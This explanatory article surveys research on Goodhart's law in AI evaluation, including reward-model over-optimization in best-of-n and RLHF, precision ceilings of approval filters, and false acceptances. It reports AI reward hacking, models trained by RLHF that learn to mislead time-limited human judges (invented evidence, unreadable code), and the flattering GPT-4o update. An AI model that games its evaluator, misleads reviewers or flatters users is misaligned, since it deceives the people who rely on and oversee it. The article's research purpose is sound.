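The *causal* form arises when someone changes the measure directly. Suppose neighbourhoods where many people sign up for flood warnings suffer less damage, mainly because well-organised neighbourhoods both sign up and keep their drains clear. If the city then enrols every household automatically, sign-ups rise to 100% but the drains stay as they were. If the city had used sign-ups only to choose between neighbourhoods, they would have remained a fair guide to which ones were well organised.

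In the *adversarial* form, someone with different goals exploits the measure. A construction company that knows the panel counts costs only over thirty years can design a barrier that needs a very expensive overhaul in year 31. The city can also create the problem through incentives, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If the city pays landowners for every hectare of wetland they restore, some will drain a wetland first to get paid for restoring it.

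An adversary makes rare failures common. An honest proposer might write the river-trapping barrier once in a thousand drafts, so a short list usually wouldn't include it. But a company that has found the panel's blind spot can submit that barrier every time, and the barrier will win even on a list of two.

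## What happened when researchers selected against reward models?

In experiments with reward models, selection has often made outputs better at first and then worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in OpenAI language models trained to summarise Reddit posts. The models were trained against an early version of the reward model, some much harder than others, and paid labellers compared their summaries with human-written ones. Mild training improved the summaries. Stronger training made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. *Over-optimization* means selecting so hard on a score that quality falls while the score still rises.

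The same researchers also tried best-of-n, ranking summaries either by a reward model or by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

Tracing such curves in detail takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human labellers.

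### A model in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues used the scores of one reward model, which they called the gold model, as the measure of quality. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A proposer with 1.2 billion parameters answered a wide range of written instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train the evaluators, which were reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

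Each evaluator then chose the best of n answers, and the gold model scored the winner. Average quality rose with n and later fell, along a curve that the researchers fitted with

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the average gain in quality over a single random answer, in standard deviations, and KL comes from the usual formula for best-of-n. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

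The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. Since KL is the square of d, this happens at four times the KL of the peak.

Suppose quality peaks at 25 candidates, where KL is 2.26 nats. The formula then gives these values:

| Candidates | KL (nats) | Gain, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 84% |
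| 25 | 2.3 | 100% |
| 250 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 62% |
| 23,000 | 9.0 | 0% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −22% |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so any list of 5 to 250 candidates gets more than four-fifths of the maximum gain. If the city's panel followed this curve, going from 200 flood plans to 400 would cut the gain from 86% to 76% of its maximum. That is a modest loss, but the city would also have to pay for the 200 extra plans. At 60,000 candidates, the winner would be worse on average than a plan picked at random. Finding the peak for a real evaluator takes calibration data, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to choose the number of candidates.

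### Evaluator size, data and proposer size

Over-optimization was less severe with larger evaluators. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as evaluators grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak quality for evaluators of different sizes.

More training data also raised quality and reduced over-optimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while 8,000 different ones helped considerably. A city that wanted to train a reward model on its panel's choices would therefore need to collect new comparisons rather than repeat a small set.

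The proposer with 6 billion parameters wrote better answers at the start than the one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from selection. The researchers thought a stronger proposer might over-optimize much sooner, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. The experiment tested only two sizes, both tiny by today's standards, so it is weak evidence about current proposers.

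### Training instead of selecting

Gao and colleagues also trained the proposer by reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator. Quality again rose and fell, but a different formula fitted better:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log d = α/β. Between those two points, d grows by a factor of about 2.7, so KL grows by a factor of about 7.4, compared with four for best-of-n. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. When the researchers plotted quality against the evaluator's score, reinforcement learning gave lower quality than best-of-n at first but reached a higher peak.

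Developers commonly penalize KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the quality reached at any given KL divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The formula also gives a prediction about replacing the evaluator during training. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new evaluator on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k rounds together gain

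R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, grows more slowly with each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested the idea in simulations with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### What α and β have to do with Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different forms of Goodhart's law. The evaluator's score rises roughly linearly with d, and more steeply than quality. They attribute the difference between that slope and α to the regressional form, in which selection favours plans with favourable errors as well as plans of higher quality. New evaluators don't reduce this difference, because the extra term for k rounds contains β but not α.

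They attribute β mostly to the extremal form. On this reading, it falls in larger evaluators because they cope better with unfamiliar answers.

The researchers thought the adversarial form of Goodhart's law played no part in their results because the models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. They warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can. Current models are far more capable than the 1.2-billion-parameter proposer from 2022, so that warning matters more now.

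### The gold model makes mistakes too

The experiment's main limitation is that its gold standard was itself a reward model. One of the researchers' examples shows the problem. They asked the proposer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and had a small evaluator choose from longer and longer lists of answers.

| Candidates | Winning answer | Evaluator's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
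| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so the step from 10 candidates to 30,000 was counted in the experiment as a small improvement on this question. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages plotted in the curves, but averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that the gold model makes consistently.

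In terms of the city example, Gao and colleagues tested a junior panel by asking how much a senior panel liked its choices. The test won't detect the error if handsome drawings mislead both panels. The researchers note that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, which is one reason their results might not carry over to real evaluators. They also say that a second source of over-optimization is the mismatch between people's labels and what people really want, which their experiment leaves out. The experiment therefore did not measure the gap between what people approve and what is good. Later tests of remedies, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), used the same set-up and share this limit.

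### Later experiments with model judges

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested three of these methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

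Quality rose and then fell as KL increased, even though there was no separate evaluator to exploit. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the three methods, which also kept the model closer to its starting point.

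Aouad and colleagues returned to best-of-n with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their evaluators had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they drew up to 8,192 answers to each question. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, from 600 to 300,000 and measured how it affected the best quality reachable at any n. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues found that peak quality rose almost exactly in line with √log M. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

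They explain the rule with a simplified model in which knowing one output's quality doesn't help predict another's. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and the evaluator learns nothing about any others. It can at most identify the best of those 2M, so the gain grows as slowly as the highest score in a list of that length. If the gain were simply proportional to √log M, doubling what an evaluator achieves with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

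Newer evaluators are often language models that write out a verdict instead of producing a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train story writers. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned to predict, with 79% accuracy, which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. They expressed its preferences among the writers' stories as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

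In one run, where a judge with 4 billion parameters reasoned before each verdict, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would pick the peak version's stories over the later version's about 85% of the time. With a judge of the same size that answered directly, the writer's rating peaked at 961.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but training with the direct judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that evaluators with the same error on test data hold up equally well under selection. The story-writing results suggest that accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well an evaluator holds up, at least in training. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the results don't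 show that reasoning itself did the harm. A smaller check with another model as the gold standard was inconclusive.

### Human ratings, but only gentle selection

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gradually gave more weight to outputs with higher scores, rather than picking one winner, and calculated how the average human rating changed.

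For small amounts of optimization, they proved that the gain is approximately

A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. Choi and colleagues' formula for A is equivalent to √2 times the correlation between score and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. For a perfect evaluator, the first term therefore equals the bell-curve ceiling of σ√(2 × KL). B depends on more than the correlation, so two evaluators that agree equally well with people overall can still produce different results once selection starts.

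In one test on summaries, researchers used a formula and people's ratings of some outputs to predict how much selection would improve others. The average error was about 8% of the gain, compared with 14% without the formula's second term. But they tested the formula mainly up to 0.10 nats, less than the 0.19 nats that best-of-two selection uses. The results support the early part of the curve but don't show whether human ratings would later peak and fall.

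### Tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems need no gold model, because a computer can check whether the chosen answer is correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found clear declines in accuracy on such tasks. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and mostly used a small 2023 reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

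One problem asked for the difference between the amounts of laundry that Raymond and David do. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the answer is 100. Of 1,000 answers, the one the reward model scored highest was a long, tidy calculation that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. It also wasn't in the required format. Yu and colleagues think the reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers whether or not they were right.

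A similar problem has appeared in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) examines AI models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

Other experiments found little or no decline. *Whether or Where?* tested 13 reward models on five kinds of checkable task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were in programming, where one reward model's accuracy peaked when it chose between two answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one candidate, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of those three had 340 billion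 parameters, so size alone didn't prevent the loss.

The same researchers drew 256 answers per question on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. None of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answers, one of them lost 6 points on MATH-500 between n = 4 and n = 256. Hiding the question in a different way produced no clear decline, so the input format may have been partly responsible. Unlike Yu and colleagues' experiment, this one found no decline on GSM8K. The two experiments used different proposers and reward models, and either difference could explain the contrast.

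*Whether or Where?* also proves that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if average quality falls somewhere as scores rise. The effect of adding a candidate depends mainly on answers near the top 1/n of the ranking, which is about the top 3% at n = 32 and the top 0.1% at n = 1,000. A test with 32 candidates can therefore miss a fault confined to the top 0.1%.

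## What if the evaluator only accepts or rejects?

With an approval filter, ordering more plans never lowers the city's chance of getting a good one, provided the panel's error rates stay fixed. But as the number of plans grows, that chance levels off, often far below 100%.

Suppose every flood plan is either good or bad, and 5% of the proposer's drafts are good. The panel accepts 90% of the good plans and has a *false-acceptance rate* of 10%, meaning it accepts 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are good, and the panel accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 bad ones. So 140 plans pass, and only 32% of those are good.

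Whether the city draws lots among the accepted plans or builds the first one to pass, its plan has a 32% chance of being good. The number of drafts only affects whether there is an accepted plan to build. Iyengar proves the resulting formula:

success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Precision is the share of accepted plans that are good, and s is the chance that the panel accepts a single draft, here 14%. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of n drafts passes. The city succeeds 4.5% of the time with one draft, 25% with ten and 32% with a hundred. The chance of success can't exceed precision, however many drafts the city submits. This limit is the *precision ceiling*, and the city has practically reached it by the hundredth draft.

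The formula assumes that plans drafted for the same task are independent. It wouldn't hold for a proposer that kept submitting near-copies of one plan or rewrote each plan in response to the last rejection.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models. They had each of 12 models propose answers for each of the 12 to evaluate, and let the proposer try again until the evaluator accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts. The evaluator's precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) minus the proposer's original accuracy predicted how much the filter would help, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore estimate the most a filter could help by running one round of checking on problems with known answers. The gains were smallest when a model checked its own work.

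### Strict and lenient filters

When good plans are rare, false acceptances matter much more than false rejections. If the panel accepted every good plan instead of 90%, the ceiling would rise only from 32% to 34%. If it accepted 1% of bad plans instead of 10%, the ceiling would rise to 83%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that the ceiling is 100% for a proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof. If the checker wrongly rejects some valid proofs, the proposer can usually write more.

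A stricter standard tends to reject good plans as well as bad ones. For example, a strict panel might accept 45% of good plans and 1% of bad ones.

| Candidates | Success with the original panel | Success with the strict panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 32% | 68% |
| No limit | 32% | 70% |

The strict panel does worse than the other panel for a city with ten drafts but far better for one with a hundred. With a single draft, both do worse than no panel, because the city would have a 5% chance of adopting a good draft without one, and a panel can only lower that chance.

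Iyengar found this in software work. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and an AI agent had written patches for 492 of them. When the agent had one attempt at each bug, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only the patches that an AI evaluator rated at least 50% likely to be correct lowered that to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the agent had no second patch to submit instead. The evaluator also rejected some wrong patches, which doesn't raise the success rate but might help a project's users.

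Iyengar's planning method sets the pass mark using a small sample of labelled attempts. It used no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two and a stricter one for four or more. Polling more AI judges can also change the evaluator's error rates, though Iyengar found that this raised success on one benchmark but not on another.

Once a plan has passed, more drafts for the same task can't improve the odds of success, so the city can stop ordering them. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance succeeded about as often and spent 5 to 25% less.

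### Pass marks and top marks

Best-of-n has no such fixed ceiling, because its success depends on precision at the very top of the score range. In the earlier example of sound and flawed plans, where the flawed ones got lower but more widely spread marks, a filter would have these ceilings:

| Pass mark | Share of accepted plans that are sound |
|---|---|
| 65 | 73% |
| 70 | 76% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 90 | 2% |

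A city that kept its pass mark at 70 would get a sound plan about three times in four, however many drafts it ordered. Under best-of-n, more drafts would eventually push the winning mark past 90, where almost every plan is flawed. But the table also shows that a filter only protects the city while the pass mark stays fixed. If the city raised it to 90 because many plans were passing, almost every plan it accepted would be flawed, as with best-of-n.

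Best-of-n is the better rule when the top of the score range is reliable. On the software bugs, submitting the highest-scoring patch beat all three pass marks that Iyengar tested whenever there were at least two patches to choose from. With sixteen patches, it beat the best pass mark by 4.4 percentage points. A pass mark counted as failing whenever no patch met it.

Even with the same proposer, the better rule can depend on the set of questions. Iyengar compared choosing the answer with the highest score, aggregated from many weaker evaluators, with filtering answers by AI judges' pass/fail verdicts. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86 to 93% of the time, against about 81% for filtering by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, against 46 to 49% for filtering by a single judge's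 verdict.

### Late acceptances

The precision ceiling depends on the task, and it is much lower for hard tasks, where few drafts are good. If the panel accepts 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones on every task, precision is 90% when half the drafts are good, but about 8% when only 1% are.

Now suppose the city runs many competitions, half of them easy in this sense and half hard, and can't tell which is which. In each one it reads drafts in order and builds the first that passes. Among plans accepted on the first draft, 75% are good, compared with 34% on the fifth and 10% on the tenth. The share falls even though the panel is as careful as before, because nearly all the easy competitions have finished by the tenth draft, so an acceptance that late almost always comes from a hard one.

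Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Evaluators may also do worse on hard tasks, which lowers precision further. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges wrongly reject more correct answers as problems get harder. The judges tend to compare each answer with one they work out themselves, and on hard problems their own answer is more often wrong. Their ability to catch wrong answers did not change consistently with difficulty.

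In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers with PhDs in mathematics check solutions that a filter had accepted. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and the filter accepted any solution whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution, leaving out problems where the filter had accepted every attempt. The reviewers then read 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing which group they came from.

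| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that reviewers found wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the increase from 28% to 35% could easily be due to chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be. Two AI judges, given larger samples, showed the same upward trend but flagged only about a quarter to a half as many solutions.

"Wrong" here includes solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. One solution from a Llama model starts sensibly, breaks down into strings of unrelated words, and ends with the correct answer, about 2.414. Accepting it is a false acceptance if the reasoning will be used to train another model, but not if someone only needs the number.

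Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false acceptances rises with the number of attempts a problem needed, assuming the filter accepts every correct solution and has a fixed false-acceptance rate. If that rate is 10%, the proposer's most likely success rate implies an 11% chance that the accepted solution is wrong when the filter accepts one of two attempts, and a 44% chance when it accepts one of five. One acceptance in ten is the rate expected from false acceptances alone, so it is no evidence that the proposer can solve the problem.

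In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made the filter wrong by changing the reference answer to 0 for 20% of the problems. With two attempts per problem, a Llama model produced a solution matching the false answer for 4.3% of the altered problems, compared with 28.1% with sixteen attempts. But more attempts also produced many more correct solutions to train on. After four rounds of training, the model that had used sixteen attempts scored 19.1% on mathematics tests, against 12.7% for the one that had used two.

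*NOVA* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. As the system uses up the easier discoveries, valid new ones become rarer while the false-acceptance rate stays the same. If one candidate in 1,000 is a valid new discovery, and the check accepts all of those but also 1% of invalid candidates, about ten of every eleven newly accepted candidates are invalid.

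### The cost of a wrong acceptance

Late acceptances still add successes, so if building a bad plan were no worse than building nothing, the city should keep ordering drafts until one passed. But a failed barrier is usually much worse than no barrier, so an extra draft can do more harm than good on average.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off in programming. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, each with a few tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to each problem. They used the original tests as the filter and the extended ones to decide whether a program was correct. One problem is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program also converted every number to a whole number. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

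Each correct program scored 1, each wrong program that passed lost a penalty, and a run in which no program passed scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models compared, even though the score deducted nothing for extra attempts. For some combinations of model and penalty, the best limit was zero.

They explain the result with a simplified model based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves those 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These figures give the following chances that each attempt ends the search:

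| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the good, only the first attempt is worth making, and if it is ten times the good, no attempt is. Unlimited attempts make sense only if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the good.

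The best limit on attempts varied a lot between models. As the number of attempts grew, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Those models could therefore use more attempts, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was low. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They also don't estimate how harmful a wrong program is in practice, so they show how the best limit depends on the penalty but don't recommend a particular limit.

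The ceiling also limits how far extra attempts can make up for a weak proposer. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that several of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with an unlimited budget.

### Stronger proposers and fixed tests

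A stronger proposer makes fewer mistakes, but a fixed test catches a smaller share of them. Iyengar compared 17 older models on HumanEval, again using the extended tests to identify wrong programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, one of the weaker models, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The models ranked in almost the same order by false-acceptance rate as by ability.

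Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with AI judges that give pass/fail verdicts on mathematics solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models tend to contain contradictions or other surface errors, while those from strong models more often contain one early mistake, such as an overlooked case, followed by reasoning that is consistent with it.

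This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because the share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. Suppose a weak proposer is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong proposer is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) is 88% for the weak proposer and 97% for the strong one.

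That advantage can disappear if people give the strong proposer harder problems. If it were right on only 10% of them, and the tests still accepted 31% of its wrong programs, precision would fall to 26%. Similarly, a city's checklist could become much less useful if the city switched to a more capable proposer and also gave it more ambitious briefs.

Iyengar found that evaluators that give scores can be corrected by setting a separate pass mark for each model whose answers they judge. He compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same pass mark for both versions, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When he set each version's pass mark so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.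 The reward models had been giving higher scores to the larger model's answers, whether they were right or wrong.

A panel that marks out of 100 could make the same correction when a new proposer writes more polished reports, if it had plans of known quality to help it set the new pass mark. A fixed set of tests has no pass mark to move, so its owners would have to write harder tests. In both cases, someone has to remeasure the error rates whenever the proposer changes.

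## Do people approve convincing answers over correct ones?

People who judge AI answers in a few minutes approve many wrong ones, and they miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. It is less clear how much worse this gets when a system optimizes for their approval. The best-known experiment on that question reported a large effect, but other researchers later found serious bugs in its model training. The experiment also studied training, and there is less evidence about selecting among finished outputs.

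### A disputed experiment on training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches models to win approval without being right. It used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem.

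For the reading task, the researchers trained a small Llama 2 model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous AI models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

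People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

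| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 points in the last. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The judges tried at least as hard after the model was trained, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs.

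Increases like these would make an approval filter much less effective. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the judges accept 80% of those. With the false-acceptance rates in the first row, the precision ceiling would fall from 66% to 55%, only slightly above the 50% that comes from accepting everything.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which judges noticed. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easier to find. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and those models misled the judges far less often.

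Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work, but found problems in its code:

- In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but had no way to check it.
- The model in training saw only the start of most passages. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
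- In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

In the reading task, then, the model could seldom learn to answer correctly, so its main way to earn more reward was to argue better. It was as if the proposer had read only the first page of the city's brief and the panel had read none of it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

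They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model explain its reasoning before it answered. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

In another run, they again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen when they repeated the original training. Missing information therefore explains why the model didn't become more accurate. It can't fully explain the reward hacking, although Chandna and colleagues write that the hacking was "entirely due to" it.

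They didn't rerun the programming task, the reading task with the other reward model, or any of the human judging. So they showed that the corrected training makes the model more accurate, but not whether people would still fall for its remaining mistakes.

Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had withheld the passage deliberately. It argued that people with little time can't check long texts either, and that judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't read the full story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that the original paper doesn't mention withholding the passage. They accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They call it "clearly true" in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

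The human results are still informative about training with an evaluator that lacks the information to check answers. The judges had the passage, but they accepted many more wrong answers from models trained for the approval of an evaluator that didn't have it. This is poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to give the evaluator the information it needs. It is more relevant to the flood panel, which can't check how a barrier will perform in a storm thirty years from now.

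### Confident answers get better ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied ratings without training any model on them. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5, and another marked specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious, and carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers' check found fewer.

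Assertiveness and overall rating had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also seem more assertive. Either way, selecting by rating would favour assertive answers. If the same correlation held among drafts for a single question, and both followed a bell curve, the top-rated of a hundred drafts would be about 1.7 standard deviations more assertive than average. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers varied the tone on purpose.

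This does harm mainly because models can sound confident without good reason. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no relationship between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and how certain the model was internally (a correlation of 0.064). A panel that trusts a report on silt because it sounds confident would then be relying on a tone almost unrelated to how sure the proposer was.

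### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Ratings can also reward agreement with the person giving them. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

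Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI went with the users' opinion and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

OpenAI gives no figures for how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, so the case is stronger evidence that approval didn't reveal the problem than that approval caused it. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum. A user who gives a reply a thumbs-up for endorsing a rash decision doesn't yet know how the decision will turn out.

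### Choosing a model by public vote

A direct test of selection would choose the answer people rated highest out of n and measure how often that answer was correct as n increased. Each of the closest studies leaves out part of this test.

Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Wen and colleagues used, turns visitors' votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models. AI companies advertise their positions in the resulting ranking.

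*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could privately test many versions of a model in a ranking based on human approval, then publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private versions to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. If Meta published only the highest scorer, that would be best-of-27 selection by human approval. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't confirm which versions the companies chose. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

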